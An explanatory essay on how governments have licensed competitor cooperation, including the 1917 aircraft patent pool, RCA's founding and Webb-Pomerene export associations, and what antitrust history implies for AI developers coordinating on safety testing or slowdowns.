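# State-Sanctioned Industry Coordination in Technology Rivalries and Its Lessons for AI Safety

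## When competitors may cooperate: law and incentives

Antitrust law, usually called competition law outside the United States, forbids competitors to restrain trade by agreement or to monopolize a market. Governments have often relaxed or overridden it so that their own firms could cooperate against a foreign rival. The United States pressed its aircraft makers to pool their patents in 1917, let exporters sell abroad through joint associations from 1918, and helped fund joint research by its chipmakers in the 1980s. Japan had brought its computer companies into a shared chip project about a decade earlier. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated an embargo on listed goods to the Soviet bloc.

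These cases bear on current AI governance because AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for an antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together, as Law360 reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The cases are decent evidence on how rivals keep or break an agreement backed by a government. They are much weaker evidence on whether such an agreement would make anyone more careful, because most of the coordination was meant to win a contest and little of it was meant to improve safety.

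### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws "every contract, combination, or conspiracy in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would ban any business partnership, since partners agree not to compete with each other. The Supreme Court decided long ago that the Act prohibits only unreasonable restraints, according to an overview of the antitrust laws by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares enforcement with the Department of Justice. Courts use two tests to decide whether a restraint is unreasonable.

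Under the per se rule, courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal without further inquiry and hear no justification for them. The rule covers agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or rig bids, and usually agreements to limit output. Justia's *Antitrust Law Cases Outline* summarizes the leading case, *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), as holding that firms that fix prices cannot defend themselves by pointing to the abuses they meant to cure.

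Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which governs most American antitrust cases. According to the FTC, a court looks at what the firms agreed, what harm could follow, and whether they needed the agreement to achieve some benefit to competition. Courts sometimes apply the rule of reason even to a restraint that looks like a per se violation, either because judges have little experience with that kind of arrangement or because the product could not exist without it. College sports are the standard example of such a product, since teams must agree on the rules of a game before they can sell it.

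If two frontier labs (companies that train the most capable AI models) test each other's models for dangerous abilities, a court would probably apply the rule of reason. If they also agree to stop training a type of model when either lab's model of that type fails a test, they have agreed to limit output. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sees a considerable risk that a court would condemn such a contract per se. A lab that pauses without any understanding with others is very likely outside section 1, because the offense requires an agreement.

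It is less clear whether safety counts under the rule of reason, where the benefits weighed are benefits to competition. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat AI firms that agree to slow the rollout of new capabilities. One contributor objected to weighing competitive harm against other kinds of benefit, and thought the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers* arguably rules it out. The engineers in that case had defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures, and the Court rejected the defense. Another contributor thought the ordinary rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation. The two views are compatible on joint testing, which may well improve the product, but they conflict on an agreed delay.

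Antitrust penalties are heavy enough to make lawyers cautious. A court can fine a corporation up to $100 million and an individual up to $1 million, and can send the individual to prison for up to ten years. If the conspirators' gains or their victims' losses exceed $100 million, the maximum fine rises to twice those gains or losses. Prosecutors mostly reserve criminal charges for clear and intentional violations such as price fixing. But injured private parties can sue for three times their losses, and state attorneys general can bring cases too. So even if one of these parties promises not to take a firm to court for cooperating with a rival, the others still can.

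### How governments give permission

The most complete form of permission is an antitrust exemption, a statute that places defined conduct outside antitrust law. The Webb-Pomerene Act of 1918, the exemption that recurs most in the history of trade rivalry, lets competing firms form an export association to sell abroad jointly. The association needs no advance approval, but it must file its articles of agreement and annual reports with the FTC. According to the 2017 guidelines on international enforcement from the Department of Justice and the FTC, the exemption covers only goods, lapses when the conduct harms competition inside the United States or injures a domestic competitor, and gives no protection from foreign antitrust authorities.

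Congress added an advance certificate in 1982, with the Export Trading Company Act. Exporters describe what they plan to do together, and the Secretary of Commerce certifies the plan if the Department of Justice concurs. Applicants must show that they will not substantially lessen competition at home or restrain a rival exporter, unreasonably affect American prices, use unfair methods against other exporters, or sell goods that come back to the United States. The Department of Commerce normally has 90 days to decide, according to its *Export Trading Company Act FAQ*. A certificate stops federal and state antitrust suits over the conduct it lists. Private plaintiffs can still sue, but only for their actual losses, and the court presumes the conduct was legal. About 80 certificates were active in 2017.

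Congress gave joint research weaker protection by limiting damages. It passed a law for research ventures in 1984 and extended it to joint production with the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*. Courts must judge a venture covered by the Act under the rule of reason, rather than treat it as illegal per se. They may still find the venture illegal, but if the partners notify both agencies within 90 days of signing their agreement, a successful plaintiff generally gets actual damages rather than triple damages.

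The exclusions in that Act matter for AI because many of the safety proposals that people find most interesting are agreements to refrain from something. The Act does not cover agreements that divide a market or limit what members produce outside the venture. It also does not cover agreements that keep members out of other research, except to protect proprietary information. Congress therefore made it easier for competitors to work together but left them legally exposed if they agree to hold back.

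Firms can also seek a guidance letter from the Department of Justice by describing proposed conduct and asking whether the Department would sue. The Department's *What Is A Business Review?* explains the procedure. The Department generally replies that it has no present intention to sue, that it declines to state its intentions, or that it will sue if the firms go ahead. For joint ventures and exchanges of information, it aims to reply within 60 to 90 days of a full submission but has no firm deadline. The letter states only the Department's current intentions, so private plaintiffs and the states can still sue.

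The agencies also publish general guidelines, but in December 2024 they withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) lists the withdrawal among the sources of legal uncertainty for AI developers. The agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance in February 2026 (Department of Justice, *Agencies Launch Joint Public Inquiry for Consideration of Guidance on Collaborations*) and were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Most of the experts on the Chamber's AI panel preferred such guidance to an exemption, and several did not trust Congress to write a good exemption.

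The last form is compulsion, which American law treats differently from encouragement. In the 2017 guidelines, the two agencies give a hypothetical case in which three foreign governments urge their producers of a commodity to reduce supply, and one then orders it, with substantial penalties for refusal. The producers under orders have a defense in American law, provided that they can carry out the order entirely within their own government's territory. Producers who cut supply only because their governments encouraged it have no such defense, however strong the encouragement.

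American officials cannot grant antitrust immunity just by encouraging competitors to cooperate either. In *Socony-Vacuum*, the oil companies pointed out that federal employees had known about their program. The Court answered that even if officials had "winked at" it, the companies would not have been immune, because Congress had prescribed one route to immunity and they had not taken it. A minister or White House adviser who tells competitors to work things out among themselves therefore gives them very little legal protection.

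### Why rivals race when all would gain from restraint

Felstead's case for cooperation starts from Amanda Askell and colleagues' 2019 definition of a race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes that defecting is in its own interest.

Suppose two developers would each like three more months to test a model before release. Releasing now looks better to each of them whatever the other does, because it gains customers, investors and staff if the other waits and avoids losing them if the other doesn't. So both release, and neither gets the extra three months. This can happen even if both take the danger seriously. An OpenAI safety researcher made the same point on resigning in 2024, saying that a lab may sincerely want to act responsibly, but "others can still cut corners to catch up", which pushes everyone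 to speed up.

Caution does not always lose a firm business, although the racing argument assumes it does. A careful firm may do better than a hasty one if customers avoid unsafe products or regulators penalize the firms that sell them. Felstead concedes that developers may have some profit motive to be safe, but argues that fierce competition can distort it. The strength of that motive at any given time is an empirical question, and the results of formal models of the race depend heavily on the strength assumed.

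An agreement can get rivals out of the trap if each can see that the others are keeping it and each would lose something by breaking it. It also has to deal with firms or countries that haven't joined and can gain from the members' restraint. Two developers who wait three months achieve little if a third takes their customers in the meantime.

A cartel, a group of competing firms that agree on prices, output or markets instead of competing on them, faces the same difficulty. All the members gain from a high price, but each is tempted to undercut it, and an outsider can undercut them all. Antitrust law deliberately leaves that temptation in place because buyers benefit when cartels collapse. A safety pact differs from a price cartel in who profits from the restraint, but this can be hard for outsiders to judge, especially when the firms would profit too. One contributor to the Chamber's panel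 pointed to a long history of industry groups setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

### What a foreign rival changes

Antitrust law exists mainly to protect buyers at home. When American firms agree on a price for customers in Brazil, those customers pay for it and the profit comes back to the United States. A government can tolerate that more easily than the same agreement aimed at its own voters. The Webb-Pomerene exemption and the 1982 export certificate follow this logic, since both depend on the harm staying abroad.

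Governments also worry that foreign rivals face looser rules. When Congress passed the 1982 Act, a Cato Institute article reported that some observers blamed the weakness of American trading companies on banking and antitrust obstacles that European and Japanese traders did not face. The article was skeptical of the remedy, arguing that the Act added new regulatory burdens. Similar concerns lay behind the research law. Its supporters argued that the threat of litigation was holding back American technology, and the Department of Justice's *Filing a Notification Under the NCRPA* still lists the competitiveness of the United States in world markets among the law's aims. The statute also directs courts to consider worldwide capacity, where appropriate, when they define the market, which can make a group of firms that looks dominant in one country look modest.

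Firms have most often won permission to cooperate in sales or research by arguing that they face a strong foreign competitor. That competitor is also a reason to forbid a coordinated slowdown, in which AI developers agree to limit how fast they improve their models, because a competitor outside the agreement would gain from it. Advocates of a slowdown therefore have to overcome this argument unless the agreement can include the foreign competitor.

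### What states have asked firms to do together

States have asked competing firms to cooperate in four ways. The first is to sell together, as export associations do. The second is to jointly withhold goods or technology from an adversary, usually under export controls, which are government rules that forbid or license the sale of listed items to listed buyers or countries. The third is to do research together in a consortium whose members fund the work, often with government help, and share the results. The fourth is to hold up prices together, typically to settle a complaint of dumping, which means selling abroad below the home price or below cost. American trade law gives some of these settlements implied immunity from antitrust law, even when they fix prices and quantities, as long as the parties follow the statute's procedure.

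A safety commitment is a promise by an AI developer to test, limit, delay or disclose something in order to reduce harm, even if this weakens its competitive position. Commitments to test and disclose look most like joint research, which the law treats leniently. Commitments to limit and delay are closer to price agreements and to the withholding of technology under embargoes. But firms under an embargo kept improving the technology they withheld from an adversary, while a coordinated slowdown would require firms to hold back their own progress, a considerably greater demand.

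### Five questions for each case

Export associations, embargoes and research consortia differ too much for a single verdict, but the same five questions apply to all of them.

1. What did the firms agree to limit? Some arrangements limited prices, sales or the use of patents. Others limited nothing and simply added a joint project to what each firm was already doing, and their success tells little about whether rivals can hold back together.
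2. Whom was it aimed at? The target might be a foreign competitor, a military adversary, customers at home or a physical hazard such as pollution. The stated target and the party that ended up paying were not always the same.
3. Who checked compliance? The members may have watched one another, a government may have inspected them, or nobody may have looked. Price and output are fairly easy to measure. How careful a company has been is not.
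4. What happened to outsiders? They may have grown rich on the members' restraint. They may also have found themselves shut out, in which case the arrangement entrenched the firms inside it.
5. How did it end? Members defected from some arrangements and prosecutors broke up others. The embargo on the Soviet bloc outlasted the Soviet Union by a little over two years, while the export exemption of 1918 is still in force.

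## The aircraft patent pool and the founding of RCA, 1917–1932

During and just after the First World War, the United States government twice pressed rival companies to combine their patents because it feared the country was falling behind. In 1917 it pushed aircraft makers into a patent pool, in which firms license their patents to one another on common terms. In 1919 Navy officers persuaded General Electric (GE) not to sell its best radio transmitter to a British company, and GE founded the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) to use it. Neither body had an antitrust exemption, and the Justice Department sued RCA in 1930 and the aircraft pool in 1972.

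### How the aircraft pool worked

The Wright brothers kept their airplane level by twisting its wings in opposite directions. Their 1906 patent claimed any system that moved the sides of the wings in opposite directions. Glenn Curtiss, a motorcycle builder turned aircraft maker, used hinged flaps instead, and by 1915 every other maker did too. The Wrights sued Curtiss in 1909, and Orville Wright won in 1914. Curtiss then made a small change to the flap controls, which forced the Wright company to sue again (Bittlingmayer, 1988, *Property Rights, Progress, and the Aircraft Patent Agreement*).

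Orville Wright sold his company, and its successor, Wright-Martin, demanded $1,000 per airplane from other makers. Some paid, but others hesitated to take military contracts for fear of a lawsuit. In January 1917 the secretaries of war and the navy asked the industry to settle, and the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a government body, proposed a pool. According to *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy*, an online museum's history, Wright-Martin wanted a royalty of 5 percent and the government offered 1.25 percent. The committee could promise large orders to firms that joined, and it could threaten condemnation, in which the government would take over the patents. Wright-Martin and Curtiss gave in that June and immediately received multimillion-dollar contracts.

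The firms set up the Manufacturers Aircraft Association in July 1917 to run the pool. Members paid $1,000 to join and $200 for each airplane they built. Wright-Martin received $135 of the $200, Curtiss $40 and the association $25. Each company's royalties would stop once it had collected $2 million or its patent expired. Members licensed nearly all their other airplane patents, including future ones, to one another for free. A member could ask for a royalty on a new patent if, for example, the invention was a radical departure or had cost a great deal to develop. Three arbitrators decided such claims, with no appeal to the courts. Between 1929 and 1935 they considered 159 patents, refusing payment for 87 and granting it for 51.

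The pool held together because it included future patents. Otherwise, as Bittlingmayer points out, each firm would have kept its new patents out while using everyone else's for free, and the pool would have collapsed. Members who left could not withdraw their patents. They accepted these terms before anyone knew who would own the next valuable invention, which is probably the easiest time to get rivals to agree.

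The pool limited only what members could charge one another for inventions. It set no prices or production quotas, and it left out engines and instruments. Compliance was easy to check because the royalty depended on the number of airplanes a firm built. *Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma*, a conference paper on the association's early politics, notes that the pool soon held nearly 200 patents, which the government could now use without separate negotiations. It adds that critics attacked the arrangement at once. The attorney general cleared it in October 1917, but many people still resented the $200 fee. The navy secretary again threatened condemnation, and the members cut the royalties in half.

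The pool was meant to speed up war production, but after the war American makers used its main patent, the Wright patent, to keep out cheap surplus European airplanes. They also asked Congress for protection, but Congress did not put aircraft in the tariff until 1922. Until then, the industry relied mainly on court injunctions under the patent.

### Was there a deadlock to break?

Katznelson and Howells (2015), in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up*, reject the popular account that the government used the pool to rescue the aircraft industry from its own patents. They argue that patents never kept anyone out of a market in which the government was the main buyer, and that officials invented the deadlock. In a summary for Oxford University Press (2014), they add that the Wrights licensed their patent early and widely, and never stopped Curtiss from manufacturing even after beating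 him in court. *Patent Wars Sidebar*, which reviews their findings, reports that production, patenting and investment were rising before 1917. Manufacturers repeatedly told the government that they could fill larger orders. Wright-Martin's 5 percent royalty was not unusually high, since European makers typically paid more for aircraft patents.

*Yes, The Aviation Industry Was Nearly Derailed by the Wright Brothers' Patent* (2015), a rebuttal on the patent-policy blog Patent Progress, disputes one of the paper's main contentions and treats the paper as support for the case against patent reform.

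Conversable Economist's *After the Wright Brothers Why Did US Mostly Lose the Airplane Market* (2015) quotes the historian Tom Crouch, who considers it "beyond doubt" that America had fallen far behind Europe by 1917. But this lag doesn't show that patents were the cause, because European governments had been buying aircraft for a war since 1914 and the American government had not. Rising production doesn't show that the patents were harmless either, since it might have risen faster without the lawsuits. The $1,000 payments show that the patent was costly, but a firm that pays a royalty can still build airplanes. On balance, the evidence suggests a quarrel over price more than a halt in production.

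The two sides disagree less about what the government did. Bittlingmayer, who accepts that the patent dispute was a real obstacle, also attributes the modest royalties to the threat of government action. Whether or not the dispute was a real obstacle, the industry's main customer used its buying power and a legal threat to push down the price of two firms' patents. A government that buys only a small share of an industry's output would have much less to offer firms, though it could still threaten legal action.

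### The case against sharing future inventions

By 1933 the pool had paid out $4.36 million in royalties, including $2 million each to the Wright and Curtiss companies. By one count, officials investigated the pool at least twenty times between 1917 and 1935. A federal commission concluded in 1935 that it was "the very antithesis of monopoly".

The Department of Justice took the opposite view in March 1972, when it sued the association and 20 present and former members. The complaint, *United States of America v. Manufacturers Aircraft Association, Inc* (1972), accused them of eliminating competition in research. Members had to share all their airplane patents, and none could buy rights from an outside inventor on terms that shut out the rest. The eight largest aircraft firms were all members, and in 1966 they did 88 percent of the country's aircraft work by value. The four largest did 67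 percent. Donald Baker, an antitrust official, called the pool "a sort of insurance arrangement against being out innovated by others". The members settled, and the pool ended. Judge Lasker's supplementary order in *United States of America v. Manufacturers Aircraft Association, Inc., et al* (1975) confirms that the court entered final judgment on November 12, 1975.

Bittlingmayer thinks the case was misconceived. Douglas's share of the American airline fleet went from zero in 1932 to 93 percent in 1944 and 27 percent in 1965, which is good evidence that pool members competed to sell airplanes rather than acting as a cartel. Only 121 of the 1,548 aerospace patents issued from 1968 to 1972 belonged to the pool. This is weaker evidence, because the number would also be low if sharing had made patents less worth having. Neither figure shows how much research the firms would have done without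 the pool.

The feature Baker objected to might appeal to someone who wants to calm a technology race such as the one in AI. If rivals automatically get access to each other's inventions, they gain less from being first. But there is little sign that the pool slowed manufacturers down. Airliners cruised at under 200 miles per hour in the 1930s and over 500 in the 1960s, and manufacturers kept competing on design, engines and price.

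### Why the Navy opposed the Marconi sale

Unlike the aircraft pool, which began with a dispute among American firms, RCA began with a foreign company's bid for American technology. GE had developed the Alexanderson alternator, a large machine that produced continuous radio waves powerful enough to cross an ocean, and no rival transmitter was as good. British Marconi, the leading radio company, wanted exclusive use of it. *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963), the Navy's official history, reports that Marconi offered $3,048,000 for 24 complete transmitters. When GE also asked for royalties, Marconi offered another $1 million instead.

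Britain already dominated the world's undersea telegraph cables, and Commander S. C. Hooper, a Navy radio officer, warned his superiors that the sale would give it control of long-distance radio too. On April 7 and 8, 1919, he and Rear Admiral Bullard, the director of naval communications, met Owen Young and other GE directors in New York. The directors said that no American company could afford the machine, and that they owed it to their shareholders to recover the more than $1 million they had spent on it. Bullard took Young aside and told him that President Wilson himself wanted the technology kept in American hands. The directors voted to break off the sale talks, although no law required them to. The evidence for Wilson's role is thin. It depends largely on the recollections of Young and Wilson's doctor, and nobody examined it until 1929, when both Wilson and Bullard were dead.

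That left GE with an expensive machine and no customer. The officers suggested that GE start its own international radio service. Young replied that it would fail without a government charter granting it a monopoly, and the officers agreed to help him get one. Under a draft completed in May, the Navy would urge Congress to give the new company an American monopoly of low-frequency radio, the kind used over long distances. Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels would not sign until he had consulted colleagues in the cabinet and Congress, because the plan appeared to create a monopoly. GE went ahead without him. Naval officers had therefore encouraged RCA's founding, but the company had no legal protection, much like the oil companies that later lost in the Supreme Court in *Socony-Vacuum*.

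### How the partners divided radio

The quickest way into the business was to buy American Marconi, British Marconi's affiliate in the United States, which already had stations, patents and trained staff. The British directors sold their shares in September 1919, partly because they feared that Congress would ban foreign control of American stations. GE incorporated RCA in October, with articles that required its directors and officers to be American citizens and limited foreigners to 20 percent of the voting stock. The board invited the government to send a naval officer to its meetings, and the Navy nominated Bullard.

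RCA still lacked patents, and no single company owned enough of them to build a complete radio system. Nobody could legally make the three-element vacuum tube, a key component, without a deal among the owners. In January 1920 the Navy wrote to ask GE and the telephone company AT&T to reach one. RCA and its partners solved the problem with a series of cross-licenses. The dates here come from the later consent decree, U.S. District Court, D. Delaware's *United States v. Radio Corporation of America et al* (1932), and the terms come from Howeth.

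| Date | Partner | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| November 1919 | GE | GE makes the equipment; RCA is its exclusive seller and stays out of manufacturing |
| July 1920 | AT&T | The companies split radio into telegraph and telephone uses; AT&T buys $2.5 million of RCA stock |
| June 1921 | Westinghouse | GE makes 60 percent of the equipment RCA sells and Westinghouse 40 percent |

Westinghouse had first tried to compete. It bought a smaller radio company and sent its president to Europe to find partners, but Young had already signed up most of them. Westinghouse then paid $335,000 for patents that RCA's owners badly wanted to use. It might have become a serious competitor at that point, but it traded the patents for a place in the group.

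The partners agreed to stay out of one another's lines of business, a much stronger restraint than the aircraft makers had accepted. Public broadcasting, which the partners had not foreseen in their 1920 agreement, soon upset this arrangement. Within a few months, GE and AT&T were heading for a dispute over which of them had the broadcasting rights. AT&T eventually sold its RCA stock.

RCA began cooperating with foreign companies just as quickly. It signed an agreement to exchange messages with British Marconi before the end of 1919. In 1921 it formed a consortium for South America with British Marconi and the leading French and German companies. The four were formally equal partners, but the American chairman could veto decisions that he considered unfair to a minority. The Navy approved the arrangement, although its officers had blocked the sale of the alternator to British Marconi two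 years earlier.

### The Navy turns against RCA

In 1920 RCA refused to sell vacuum tubes to competing radio operators, or to shipowners who did not take its equipment or maintenance service. This surprised the naval officials who had promoted the agreement with AT&T so that the public could buy tubes. RCA also refused to give the government rights to its patents in exchange for more than 140 government-owned ones. Hooper complained to Young, who asked for patience. The dispute affected safety because ships relied on radio to call for help. RCA did not agree to supply competing ship stations until April 1922, and then only with restrictions. Bullard's presence at board meetings had let the government express its views but had given it very little control over RCA.

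Hooper still supported a monopoly in June 1921, but by December he was telling Senator Elihu Root that monopoly was "a very bad thing" and urging support for Federal Telegraph, an American company that had won a contract to build stations in China. Young answered that competition among American stations for international traffic was "in the interest of the foreigner and to the detriment of America". This was the same national argument that had launched RCA, now used against an American competitor. In September 1922 RCA and Federal Telegraph put the China project into a joint venture, with RCA holding 70 percent.

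After the public discovered broadcasting, Americans bought 100,000 radio receivers in 1922 and 550,000 in 1923. RCA could not meet the demand, and it sued other manufacturers who tried to. The resulting anger led the House of Representatives to order a Federal Trade Commission inquiry. EBSCO's *Antitrust Prosecution Forces RCA to Restructure* dates the government's antitrust investigation to 1924. *United States v. Radio Corporation of America* (Maris, 1954) records that the Justice Department sued RCA, GE, Westinghouse and AT&T in 1930.

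The defendants settled on November 21, 1932, without a trial or any finding that they had broken the law. GE and Westinghouse had to give up half their RCA common stock within three months and the rest of their holdings within three years. Their people had to leave RCA's board within ten days, except two whom RCA could keep for up to five months. The partners could no longer enforce exclusive licenses or hold one another to promises to stay out of a business. The court dismissed AT&T from the case the same day and postponed the question of RCA's agreements with foreign companies for up to two and a half years.

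In 1942 the Justice Department asked the court to cancel the settlement decree, along with related ones, as no longer in the public interest. Judge Maris (1942) refused because the companies had gained protection from further suits over the same issues and the government was bound by its bargain. The decree stayed in force until 1985.

### Did national champions become domestic monopolies?

RCA did largely become a monopoly, and not by accident. Young and the naval officers wanted a monopoly in communication across oceans from the start, but the officers did not expect RCA to use its patents to control tubes, ship radio and home receivers as well. RCA never fully controlled receivers, as its suits against dozens of unlicensed makers show. Without RCA, the market still may not have been competitive. Howeth blames much of RCA's conduct on managers who came from American Marconi, and that company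 would itself have been in a strong position if its British parent had bought the alternator.

The aircraft pool fits the description poorly. Its members were large, but any reputable manufacturer could join, and the members' shares of the airline fleet rose and fell sharply. Both groups shared patents, but the aircraft makers gave all members the same rights, while RCA's partners gave one another exclusive territories and used their patents against everyone else. The 1932 decree struck down those exclusive terms but let the companies go on sharing patents. AI developers who pool safety research or test results would be much closer to the aircraft makers, if newcomers can join on equal terms and members remain free to work with others.

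## Export associations under the Webb-Pomerene Act, 1918 to today

The Webb-Pomerene Act of April 1918 gave American exporters an antitrust exemption, which the aircraft makers and RCA's partners did not have when they combined their patents. It lets competing firms agree on prices and divide orders for goods they sell abroad. The House passed it by 242 votes to 29 and the Senate by 51 to 11. Supporters expected small manufacturers to use it to compete with foreign cartels, but few did, and associations have handled only a small share of American exports for most of the Act's history.

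### Why Congress let exporters combine

The idea came largely from the FTC, which was less than a year old when it began studying foreign competition. Its founding law let it investigate foreign "associations, combinations, or practices" that might affect American trade, as *The Federal Trade Commission's Investigation of Foreign Trade Conditions* (1916) explains. Davies (1916), the FTC's chairman, presented early results to exporters that January and estimated that about 600 German cartels and about 130 international ones were active in foreign markets before the war. One group of 48 German manufacturers could sell a customer in China a five-cent file, or finance and build a whole province's railways, mines and power plants.

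The FTC had also written to American businesses. Of the thousands that replied, 85 percent wanted permission to cooperate in foreign trade. Most of the demand came from small makers of staple goods, who found that the cost of selling abroad alone would consume the profit. Large companies showed little interest. Sellers of lumber, coal and metals complained that foreign buyers combined and played them off against one another, so American raw materials often sold for less abroad than at home.

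In its full report of June 1916, the FTC argued that other countries had better export organizations, and that "doubt and fear as to legal restrictions" kept Americans, especially small firms, from building their own. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, quoted this passage in its 1973 review of the Act, *Clarifying Webb-Pomerene Act Needed To Help Increase U.S. Exports*.

The FTC had good evidence that foreign cartels existed and that American firms wanted to imitate them, but much less evidence that the cartels were taking sales from American firms. When the FTC asked firms whether they wanted a new legal permission, they had little reason to say no. Davies himself thought the most immediate threat to foreign trade was prosperity at home, which could make exporting seem not worth the trouble.

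The legal obstacle was also smaller than many firms believed. More than half of respondents thought the law banned joint exporting even by companies with noncompeting products, which Davies considered a misunderstanding. According to *The Impact of United States Antitrust Law on the Balance of Trade* (Goldsweig, Enborg and Walton, 1982), Representative Mondell argued during the debates on the bill that the Sherman Act had never stopped manufacturers from selling jointly abroad. If he was right, official guidance might have solved much of the problem without an exemption.

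### What the Act allows

Any two or more firms can form an association, either by contract or as a corporation. The U.S. Code's *Promotion of Export Trade* requires the association to exist solely to export goods and to do nothing else in practice. The members handle manufacturing and domestic sales themselves. The Act does not cap the members' share of their industry or require them to admit newcomers.

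Within 30 days of its creation, an association must give the FTC the names and addresses of its officers and members and a copy of its articles or contract. It must update this information every January and answer the FTC's questions about its business. An association that fails to do so loses the exemption and owes the government $100 for each day of delay.

The exemption covers the association itself and the agreements it makes in the course of exporting. The association must not harm domestic competition or rival American exporters, and it must not "artificially or intentionally" raise or lower American prices for the kind of goods it exports. The price condition is hard to apply because an association that sells more abroad may leave less to sell at home, which tends to raise the domestic price even if nobody intended it. Government officials told GAO that they found it very difficult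 to predict an association's effect on domestic business before it formed.

The Act also extends the ban on unfair methods of competition to export trade, including acts committed abroad. This protects rival exporters, but the Act does not protect foreign customers from price fixing.

The FTC has little power over an association that breaks these rules. It can summon the officers, investigate and recommend changes. If the association ignores the recommendations, the FTC can refer the matter to the attorney general. The Act does not authorize the FTC to fine the association for restraining trade or to dissolve it.

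Lawyers quickly worked out how an association could be organized. Guaranty Trust Company of New York's *Export Trade Combinations Under the Webb Law* (1918), a booklet for the bank's customers, describes several plans. In one, competitors form a sales corporation with $150,000 of capital, in which each has one vote, and make it the exclusive agent for all their exports. Its board sets each member's quota and divides orders by quota, and the corporation keeps a 2.5 percent commission. Members leave their stock with trustees as security. If a member breaks the rules, the board can buy back that member's stock for no more than face value and cancel it.

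Such an association could police its members better than most cartels can. The corporation made all the sales abroad, so a member could not quietly undercut the others there, and a member caught cheating could lose its stock. The arrangement was legal, so members could presumably enforce it in court. Another plan preserved some competition by letting the corporation ask every member for a quote on each order and buy from the cheapest.

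### How the FTC and the courts drew the limits

At first an association had to act as its members' selling agent. The FTC dropped this requirement in 1924 in a reply to silver producers known as the Silver Letter. Under the new position, quoted in Whitney's *The Causes and Consequences of Webb-Pomerene Associations* (1993), an association qualified even if it only allotted export orders and fixed the prices at which members sold for themselves. Firms could now fix export prices without sharing a warehouse, a sales office or anything else that might lower their costs.

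The FTC also told exporters that it saw no objection to agreements with foreign producers, provided that the agreements concerned markets outside the United States and had no unlawful effect at home. On this reading, exporters could make deals with the foreign cartels that Congress had passed the Act to help them compete against.

The Justice Department challenged such deals in a suit against the alkali exporters, who sold chemicals such as soda ash. The exporters argued that the Department had to wait for the FTC to investigate and make recommendations. In *United States Alkali Export Association* (1945), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors could sue at once. In 1949, a trial court held that the exemption did not cover the association's agreements to divide world markets with Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries and other foreign producers.

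The next year, in *Minnesota Mining*, a court considered an association of manufacturers that accounted for about four-fifths of American exports of sandpaper and similar abrasives. Judge Wyzanski allowed them to export through one association with fixed prices and quotas. He accepted that a successful association would probably hurt outsiders' exports and bring its members closer together at home, but he did not think Congress had meant to forbid these ordinary effects. But he ruled against the factories the manufacturers had set up together abroad, because those factories supplied foreign customers who might otherwise have bought American exports.

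In *Concentrated Phosphate Export Association* (1968), fertilizer makers had agreed on prices for shipments to South Korea that the United States was paying for as foreign aid. The Supreme Court held that the Act's antitrust exemption did not apply, because American taxpayers, not foreign buyers, were bearing the cost of the fixed price.

These rulings protected American buyers and taxpayers fairly well, but they made the exemption less certain. The Justice Department could sue an association even if it had filed its papers on time and heard nothing from the FTC.

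### Few exporters used the exemption

The associations peaked in importance around 1930, when 57 of them sold about $660 million of goods abroad, or 19.5 percent of American exports by GAO's count. In 1971, 38 associations sold $1.5 billion, or 3.5 percent of exports. Adjusted for inflation, their sales hardly grew over those four decades, while the country's exports multiplied. FTC surveys reported by Goldsweig and colleagues give lower shares, 2.3 percent for 1962 and 1.5 percent for 1976, and the 1962 figure is probably too high.

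GAO blamed legal uncertainty. One chemical industry official told its reviewers, "We won't mess with it because it's too risky." The Department of Commerce, which was supposed to promote the Act, had stopped because it did not want to encourage firms to form associations that the government might then prosecute. Another obstacle was that the Act covered only goods. Members of the National Constructors Association, whose main exports were engineering plans and know-how, spent two years and about $100,000 preparing a joint venture. They gave up after the Justice Department took the tentative view that blueprints were not "goods, wares, or merchandise". They estimated the lost exports at up to $2 billion a year, which GAO could not verify.

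The Justice Department rejected much of this account in its reply to GAO. It asked where GAO got its figure of 300 foreign cartels, since people often used "cartel" for small groups with little market power, including Japanese "recession cartels" that lasted only months. It also cited a 1967 FTC study of the Act's first fifty years, which asked associations why they had dissolved and did not find that foreign cartels or fear of prosecution was the cause.

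A later episode supports the Justice Department. In 1978 it promised to review export plans within 30 days, and it and Commerce publicized the offer in letters to 35,000 businesspeople and trade associations. Goldsweig and two colleagues report that it received one request in two years, which it approved. If fear of prosecution had been holding back billions of dollars of exports, more than one exporter would surely have asked, although some companies may have been afraid and still not asked, because they dislike showing their plans to an enforcement agency. Two of the three were lawyers at General Motors, which had no obvious reason to play down the burden of antitrust law.

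The type of product a company sold probably affected its use of export associations more than the law did. Successful associations mostly sold standardized goods such as food, chemicals, cotton, wood and paper. The leading American exports in the 1960s were complex products such as machinery, vehicles and aircraft, and their makers formed no associations. A company that sells its own design, and needs its own engineers to explain and service it, gains little from sharing a sales office with a competitor.

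The Act also did little for the small firms that had asked for it. In 1962 only two associations had more than twenty members, and in the FTC's 1977 survey two-thirds had fewer than ten. Only about a third served as their members' foreign sales arm. Many of the others mainly offered services such as market research, statistics and credit.

### Lower selling costs or cartel prices?

Supporters of the Act think that associations spread the fixed costs of exporting, so members can sell more at lower prices. Critics think that associations let members restrict supply and charge foreigners more. Savings should increase exports and cartel pricing should reduce them, but export volumes are hard to interpret because an association can both achieve savings and engage in cartel pricing, and exports can fall for other reasons.

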